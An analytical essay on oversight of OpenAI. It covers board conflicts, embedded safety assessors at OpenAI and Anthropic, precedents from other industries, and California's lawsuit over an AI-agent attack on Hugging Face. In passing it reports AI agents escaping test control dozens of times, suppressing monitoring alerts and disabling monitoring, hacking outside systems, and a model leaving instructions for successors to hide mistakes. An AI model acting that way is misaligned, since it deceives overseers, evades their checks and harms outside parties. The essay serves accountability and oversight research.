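One argument for letting directors sit on both boards is that they hear about the company's plans early and at first hand, while a separate board would depend on what the company chose to send it. Parent organisations often put their own directors on the boards of businesses they control for this reason. Conflict between two separate boards might also lead to a repeat of the chaos of November 2023.

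The strongest argument is clause 8, which requires directors to follow the mission on questions of safety, whichever board they are sitting on. On paper, this means they have no conflict in the area where one would be most dangerous.

Somebody first has to recognise that a question concerns safety. Whether to launch in October or November, or how much computing power to set aside for tests, can easily look like a business decision, and on business decisions the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. It adds that the Foundation's power to dismiss company directors means little if the people who hold it would have to dismiss themselves. Nine of the eleven would now have to do so.

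Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. None of this shows that anyone put a private interest first. But D'Angelo was one of the four members of the safety committee when OpenAI made it independent, and the company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

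Investors have some leverage over directors who sit on both boards. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of them in any twelve months. Removal is fairly unlikely, though. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shareholders' votes would have to be in favor. Investors don't have this leverage over Kolter and Christiano, who are not company directors.

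Separate boards would not remove every conflict of interest. The Foundation's stake is now worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Even a director who cares only about the Foundation's charitable work therefore has a reason to want the company to grow quickly. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models.

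A second director who serves only the Foundation modestly improves a board of eleven, since the other nine can outvote the pair. Two such directors would matter much more on a committee of four, but the memorandum requires only the safety committee's chair to stay off the company's board. The three other members named in 2024 sat on both boards after the restructuring, so the attorneys general could have achieved more by requiring a majority of the committee to serve only the Foundation.

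## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learn about the company's models mainly from the company. One remedy is to use embedded assessors, outside researchers who work inside a developer for a period, with access to internal systems, and report on its safety. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six assessors laptops and office space, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The two companies had made similar promises, but their terms differ considerably.

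### From testing models to examining companies

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI describes this as open-ended work in which each team uses its own methods to make a claim about one capability. Before GPT-5 launched, for example, outside teams studied its skill at hacking, its tendency to scheme and its ability to plan laboratory work.

Tests like these evaluate a model as a product about to go on sale. They reveal little about what the company does with the model before then, or whether the company's own monitoring works. METR argued in a January 2025 post that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework, because a model can be dangerous before its release. An unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which supports this argument.

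METR moved in stages towards examining companies. For METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic provided unredacted internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees, according to METR (2025). In early 2026 several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific", so METR can repeat it periodically without waiting for a launch. The developers still approved which private information METR could disclose.

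In this kind of review, outsiders mostly see what they ask for, so they need to know what to ask. METR's first transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, left out most of the evidence. An assessor who works inside the company for months has a better chance of noticing what is missing.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

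Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems (quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

That phrase is vague, because it could also mean the access of a new recruit in the sales department. It most naturally means the access of an employee who does similar work. In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, METR adopted roughly that standard, saying that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

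### METR's six researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR's six employees can use internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those available to Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

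Anthropic can still ask for redactions in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, METR may then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material itself. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

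METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. In the bottom tier, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission. The distinction is useful because a company could easily call all of them independent.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

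Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem here than in most audits. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, so they cannot hold its shares or take its funding. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its other support includes commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

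A separate METR report shows how much redaction can withhold from readers. On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The work predated the embedded team and ran under different arrangements. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that the public version omitted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk", including its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

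"We redacted a lot", wrote Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He justified the redactions by saying that an account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would add to the risk METR was worried about.

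I think this is a good reason but an inconvenient one, because it applies to many of the findings outsiders would most like to see. The October agreement might have allowed fewer cuts, because an explanation of why research has sped up is not customer data or legal advice, and only parts of it would concern a model's architecture. How strictly the two sides interpret those categories will matter more than the promise that METR can publish without approval.

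### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had by then tried a much smaller arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

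OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let the company redact sensitive information from it. They said that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected greater transparency in future.

METR's other team obtained a better term for its report on the Hugging Face attack, which let METR tell readers whether the redactions mattered. The pilot summary gives readers no such guidance.

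In fairness, the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of OpenAI's monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, and a detailed public list of ways to evade a monitor would help people evade it. But the secrecy should have ended once OpenAI fixed the flaws. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. Giving them the right to return and check would have placed very little burden on the company.

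### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's first phase of embedded assessments involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study AI models for safety risks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's terms at length. OpenAI says assessors will generally get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

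**Apollo** has the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether its models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. There is some basis for the concern, since OpenAI had earlier found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions telling later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

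Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Grouping the last three makes sense because the third depends heavily on the fourth. Months without a detected attempt are good evidence that models are not making any if OpenAI's monitors would catch nine attempts in ten, but very weak evidence if they would catch only one in ten.

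**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can query saved versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records. This is significantly more access than in August, when its investigators could not use the model they were investigating. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system.

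**Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and I agree. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a consultant who helps to fix a training run is badly placed to tell the public whether the run was safe. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire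 turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent.

The table compares these four agreements with Anthropic's. A dash marks a term that the published descriptions and news coverage quoted above leave unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Could models covertly subvert oversight, and would OpenAI notice? | Misbehaviour in the largest training run | Gaps in alignment tests | What models' internals reveal during training |
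| Duration | — | Four months | — | — | — |
| Systems visible | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Approved models and safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Approved staff; others once OpenAI is involved | — | Approved researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
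| Payment | No fee, under METR's general policy | — | No fee, under METR's general policy | — | — |
| Redaction rights | Limited categories | Confidential information, including evidence | — | — | — |
| Publication | Without approval | Two reports | — | — | Some findings |
| If the two sides disagree | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how a redaction or refusal limits its conclusions | — | — | — |

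As the bottom row shows, under the better agreements the remedy for an assessor who disputes a redaction is to complain in public, which works only if people are paying attention. Neither Apollo's published terms nor the reported terms at Anthropic mention a neutral person who could rule on the dispute.

### When an employee tells an assessor something

An attestation is a formal company statement confirming something an assessor learned informally, so that it can go into a published report. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI provides an attestation or Apollo can establish it independently.

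In an invented case, an engineer wants to tell Apollo that OpenAI switched off its monitoring of internal agents for two weekends. The lapse would matter a great deal to Apollo's third claim, because nobody could say what the models did on those weekends.

The first obstacle is the list of approved staff. If the engineer isn't on it and approaches Apollo herself, the team has to involve OpenAI before speaking with her substantively. She might reasonably decide not to talk, and the report would then not mention the episode.

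If she is on the list and tells them, there are several ways it can end:

| What happens next | What readers of Apollo's report learn |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the fact | The monitoring was off, on OpenAI's formal word |
| Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records | The monitoring was off, as Apollo's own finding |
| Apollo finds the gap, but OpenAI has the records redacted as confidential | Apollo's conclusion, with less evidence and an explanation of what the redaction does to it |
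| OpenAI declines to attest, and Apollo cannot establish the fact | OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |
| Apollo decides not to ask, and cannot establish the fact | Nothing |

A rule like this is sensible because the engineer might be mistaken, or might have heard about planned maintenance during which a second monitor took over. An assessor who published every informal remark would publish many errors and lose the company's cooperation. An attestation also makes the company accountable for a specific statement, which the oral briefings at the end of the WilmerHale review did not do, at least publicly.

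A refused attestation is the hardest result to interpret. Readers learn that OpenAI would not confirm something, but not whether the matter was serious. If refusals are rare, each one will look bad and OpenAI will have a strong incentive to attest, but if it refuses often and cites trade secrets each time, readers will stop drawing conclusions from refusals. Apollo could help by stating how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

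OpenAI presumably also has a say in the wording. It might offer to confirm that "monitoring coverage was incomplete during part of the period", which could describe either a ten-minute outage or two unmonitored weekends. Apollo would have to either accept this wording or report that it did not get the wording it asked for.

Asking for an attestation might also expose the source. If only four people knew about the weekends, OpenAI could infer from a question about those dates that one of them had talked. OpenAI's staff have reason to consider this risk after the October dismissals. Apollo can reduce it by asking for a whole quarter's monitoring records and finding the gap itself, which is slower but doesn't point to anyone.

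In the same situation at Anthropic, METR would not need an attestation, because the reported terms allow it to publish without approval. Anthropic could object only if the fact fell within one of the redaction categories.

### How far this is from an employee's access

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is using outside assessors at all, and he considers the partners credible and their questions worthwhile. But he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI's announcement mentions the White House accord but not the pledge of 12 September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

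Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor with a list of approved contacts will mostly hear from people the company expected to be useful, and is unlikely to hear from an engineer worried about a problem nobody else has thought of.

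She also objected that none of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. The Hugging Face attack again supports her. Messages between staff and incident responders might have shown why the early warnings went unheeded, whereas source code and model checkpoints would not have.

Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". An intellectual property objection alone could cover almost anything at an AI company. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

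I don't find the objection to different terms convincing, because Goodfire and METR are doing different jobs and it would be odd to give them identical access. The comparison with an employee is a stronger objection. An employee on OpenAI's safety team can presumably message a colleague without asking permission, follow an argument in a channel, and change her mind about what to investigate. Apollo and Transluce cannot work like that under the announced terms. If the company had described the arrangement in September as "access to selected systems for agreed questions", it would have been accurate, and nobody would now be accusing it of breaking its word.

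### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has answered some of this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing safety claims. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

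These limits respond to a serious security concern. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR will have people working with the secrets of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular reviews of who can access what, automatic escalation of alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

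But the security argument supports some of OpenAI's restrictions much better than others. Keeping devices on the premises, as in the summer pilot, makes it harder to steal files. A list of approved contacts adds far less security, because someone who can already read source code and training data has seen more valuable secrets than most employees would mention in conversation. Restrictions on Slack access are harder to judge, because internal messages contain legal advice, personal matters and plans for unrelated products. OpenAI could open the channels that deal with safety incidents and keep the rest closed.

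Anthropic also risks leaks to a rival but still gave METR wider access. This is good evidence, though not proof, that OpenAI could have offered more access, since the companies' systems may differ in how easily they can separate one secret from another.

The point about standards is true but does not explain much, because OpenAI had examples to copy. METR had published proposals on what outside investigators need, one of them in July, and Anthropic had announced its own terms a month before OpenAI did. OpenAI's description of this as a first phase is more convincing, since a company that has never done this before may well want to start small. That claim will be easy to test when the next agreements come out. The critics will have been impatient if those agreements have wider staff lists and include some internal messages, and right if they offer the same access for narrower questions.

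### Voluntary promises and legal duties

OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". ITPro takes this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to agree. That reads a lot into OpenAI's statement, since the accord is not binding.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could keep to the accord with an auditor who checks whether controls exist but never talks to an engineer, which would fall well short of what Altman offered.

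The assessors' contracts presumably bind only the parties that signed them. If OpenAI broke its agreement with Apollo, Apollo might have a claim, but nobody else would. The announced terms also don't oblige OpenAI to renew the agreement after the four months. Bonta's memorandum with OpenAI is stronger in this respect because neither side can end it alone, but its main safety clauses concern the board committee.

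State laws are binding but require less outside assessment. California's SB 53, already in force, and New York's RAISE Act, due in January 2027, require developers to publish information about safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports and of the developer's tests. Under such a law, a developer that disliked its evaluator's findings could perhaps choose another evaluator, but it would still have to have one.

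Anthropic also backed Illinois's SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups the bill with the California and New York measures as transparency legislation. In that essay, Amodei writes that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified third parties to conduct mandatory tests for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

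Anthropic's proposal is a good one, although the company has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic already largely follows the proposed rule, which would cost its competitors more. The proposal also calls on governments to set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding and sufficient access to models, which may be its most useful part, though it is the least noticed. METR can afford to refuse fees because donors support it, but few other organisations could put six people inside an AI company for months on those terms. Without these government measures, a legal duty to hire an evaluator would create a market in which developers pay for the reports on themselves.

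## Investigations and remedies imposed from outside

Regulators, prosecutors and state attorneys general can investigate a company without its invitation, unlike METR and Apollo Research, which work inside OpenAI at its invitation and on terms it accepted. These authorities can demand evidence, publish their findings, set deadlines and punish a company that misses them. Banks, carmakers and aircraft manufacturers have been subject to these powers for far longer than AI developers have, with mixed results.

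### What a public authority adds

The biggest advantage of an investigation imposed from outside is that it can compel evidence. METR could study the Hugging Face attack only within limits set by OpenAI, which excluded the company's own conduct. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI about the same attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He could ask about oversight and safeguards whether or not OpenAI wanted to discuss them.

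However, a company can resist a subpoena by objecting that it is too broad, claiming legal privilege or handing over very little, and the authority then has to ask a judge to enforce it. The authority also does not have to publish what it learns, and many investigations end without any public statement.

Once an authority has found a problem, it has several ways to make a company change:

| Instrument | How it works | If the company fails to comply |
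|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A judge orders the company to do something or to stop doing it | The judge can hold it in contempt and fine it |
| Consent order | The company and the authority agree on terms, which a court or agency then issues as a binding order, usually without an admission of guilt | The authority can seek penalties or stricter terms |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file a criminal charge but postpone the case while the company meets their conditions | Prosecutors can take the charge to trial |
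| Compliance monitor | An outsider checks whether the company is carrying out reforms that an order or settlement requires | The monitor reports this, and the authority or judge decides what to do |

The first three create obligations, and a monitor checks whether the company meets them. An authority can use any of the three without a monitor, but it then depends heavily on the company's own reports.

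### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks, much as crash investigators study accidents. Its members came from government and the security industry. It had no subpoena power and could not fine anyone.

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The report also included a finding that a company would probably have left out of its own account. Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got the key. It admitted the error to the board in November 2023 but corrected it publicly only the following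 March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

Microsoft had already started a security programme and expanded it a month after the report. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told staff to put security first when it conflicted with other goals. The company placed deputy security chiefs inside its product groups and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and got $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, because most of it came from stock.

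The board achieved this much without legal force partly because the US government is one of Microsoft's most important customers. An AI developer that sells mainly to the public might find a critical report easier to ignore.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. It also lost the chance to return to Microsoft and check the company's changes. The dismissals showed how easily the government can abolish a body that exists only by executive order.

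### Facebook's privacy order

A 2012 consent order with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order lasting 20 years, which a court approved in 2020.

The new order changed who could decide about privacy:

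- Facebook's board had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. A separate independent committee nominates them, and Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes, cannot remove them on his own.
- Compliance officers run the privacy programme, and only the privacy committee can dismiss them.
- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify regularly that the company is complying. A false certification can bring civil or criminal penalties.
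- An outside assessor examines the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on management's word. Facebook hires the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not meaningfully change the financial incentives that had led to the violations. The company still earned its money from personal data, so the committee would be working against the rest of the business.

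In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the order. It said Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app and had misrepresented how much private data some app developers could reach. The FTC also cited the assessor, who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The agency proposed to bar Meta from making money from data about users under 18, and to stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme met the order's requirements. Meta called this "a political stunt" and went to court to challenge the agency's power to rewrite the order.

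Much of the alleged conduct took place before the new order took effect, so the case is better evidence about the old order than about the 2019 reforms, though it is sometimes cited as proof that those reforms failed. The assessor's findings are more informative about the new arrangement. The programme apparently had serious weaknesses, but an outsider found them and the regulator heard about them.

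### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank paid $185 million to settle with regulators in September 2016. Its independent directors then commissioned an inquiry and published a report of more than 100 pages in April 2017.

They blamed a decentralised structure that had let the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, resist scrutiny. In 2015 managers had told a board committee that the bank had dismissed about 230 people over the practices. The directors learned the real figure, about 5,300 over five years, only from the 2016 settlement. Safety reporting at OpenAI failed in a similar way, with problems understated as they were reported upward. The board took back another $75 million in pay from Tolstedt and the former chief executive, John Stumpf.

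The investigation at Wells Fargo was excellent compared with the WilmerHale review, since it produced names, numbers and a public document. The Federal Reserve still thought it was not enough. In February 2018 it issued a consent order that barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The order gave the bank 60 days to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management, and called for an independent review by the end of September 2018.

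The cap stayed until June 2025. Unlike a fine, which ends once it is paid, the cap cost the bank more each year that it failed to satisfy the regulator. That gave executives a reason to finish the dull parts of the work, such as giving risk managers authority over business units. The Federal Reserve could also adjust the cap, and in 2020 it loosened it so that the bank could lend to small businesses during the pandemic.

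The cap lasted seven years, though, and much of the cost fell on shareholders and employees who had done nothing wrong. It probably lasted that long both because the Federal Reserve was rigorous and because the bank was slow.

A similar limit on an AI developer might cap the computing power it can use for training until an outsider confirms that its monitoring works. No American regulator has clear authority to impose such a limit.

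### Boeing with and without a monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the flight control software involved. In January 2021 the company entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

The agreement did not include an independent monitor. The Department of Justice reasoned that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor the work of senior management, and let Boeing report on its own compliance programme. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Bolts that should have held it in place were missing. In May the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate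 programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing said it had honoured the terms.

A monitor might not have prevented the accident. The agreement concerned fraud against a regulator, so a monitor with that mandate would have studied what employees told the FAA, not how mechanics recorded the removal of a panel. The stronger criticism of the decision not to appoint one is that the department had to rely mostly on Boeing's account for three years and announced the breach only after the accident had drawn wide attention.

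Later attempts to appoint a monitor failed. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because the selection process included a diversity provision and partly because it gave Boeing a say in the choice and the court almost none. In 2025 the Justice Department replaced the plea with a non-prosecution agreement and dropped the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion and to hire a compliance consultant, who has less authority than a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November but criticised the agreement as inadequate for public safety.

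After the panel blew out, the FAA limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month. It did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. Like the Wells Fargo cap, the limit made growth depend on a regulator's confidence, and the FAA could impose it without waiting for the criminal case.

### Who chooses and pays the monitor

In a typical American settlement, the company proposes several candidates for monitor, prosecutors pick one, and the company pays for the monitor's work. It is hard to avoid having the company pay, because making taxpayers pay for its misconduct would be unfair. But monitors are often former prosecutors at large law firms that may want other corporate clients later, and a monitor who is harsh with one company may never be proposed by another.

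Monitors can be too expensive, because they bill by the hour and have some reason to keep finding work. In May 2025 the Department of Justice told its criminal prosecutors to impose monitors only when the benefits outweigh the expense, and to cap their fees.

The public might not see a monitor's findings. After the bank HSBC admitted to failures in its controls against money laundering, a monitor reported on its progress. One of the bank's customers asked to read the report, but in 2017 an appeal court refused, holding that it was not a judicial document to which the public had a right of access. A monitor can therefore be independent and thorough without outsiders learning anything. By contrast, anyone can read METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, although it was redacted and narrow in scope.

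Some problems with monitorships are easy to fix. The authority or a judge could choose the monitor from their own list, pay the monitor from a fund the company contributes to, and require a public version of each report. A monitor at an AI developer would also need engineers who can read logs and run models, and few law firms have them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His case centres on the Hugging Face attack but covers much more. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes the 31-page filing, whose allegations no court has tested. Bonta pleads his facts on "information and belief".

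Bonta has two legal theories. One relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

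OpenAI's own August report helps him because it says that staff had seen agents using an improvised message board weeks before the attack and had let the tests continue. But the state still has to match specific promises to specific failures, because a general assurance that a company takes security seriously is hard to prove false.

The other theory is public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct harming a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs its value to society.

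A California appeal court applied the doctrine to manufacturers in 2017, holding that companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The lead paint was still on the walls when that case came to court, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has since rebuilt the test environment that failed. Bonta points out in response that in early October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If a judge accepts that the danger continues, the nuisance claim becomes much stronger.

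### What the 80 incidents are

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The public does not know what OpenAI counted as losing control, so the list might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a government server.

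The gap between 80 and 27 may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI's September framework sets no deadline for complex cases. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In reply, the state cites the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Both could be right, because that break-in could be serious but less severe than the Hugging Face incident. A table giving the date, system affected and harm for each of the 80 would settle most of this dispute.

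Even so, a public authority can obtain information that an independent investigation leaves out. METR's mandate did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and it took a state investigation to get the company to give a total.

### The dispute over evidence

Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting that investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His office says OpenAI left "detailed questions" unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state also alleges the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

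OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times. But a company chooses what to explain in a briefing, and a document request lets the investigator look for what it did not mention. On the other hand, Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, and large companies routinely take longer than that to negotiate what they will produce. The subpoena, OpenAI's written objections and a list of what it handed over would show who was being unreasonable.

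The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the same evidence. In discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony, and a judge can resolve disputes and punish refusals. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". That depends partly on OpenAI not settling early. A settlement could bring faster changes, but the public might never see the internal messages.

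### What California wants

The state wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be very large. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, based on the number of individual misleading communications.

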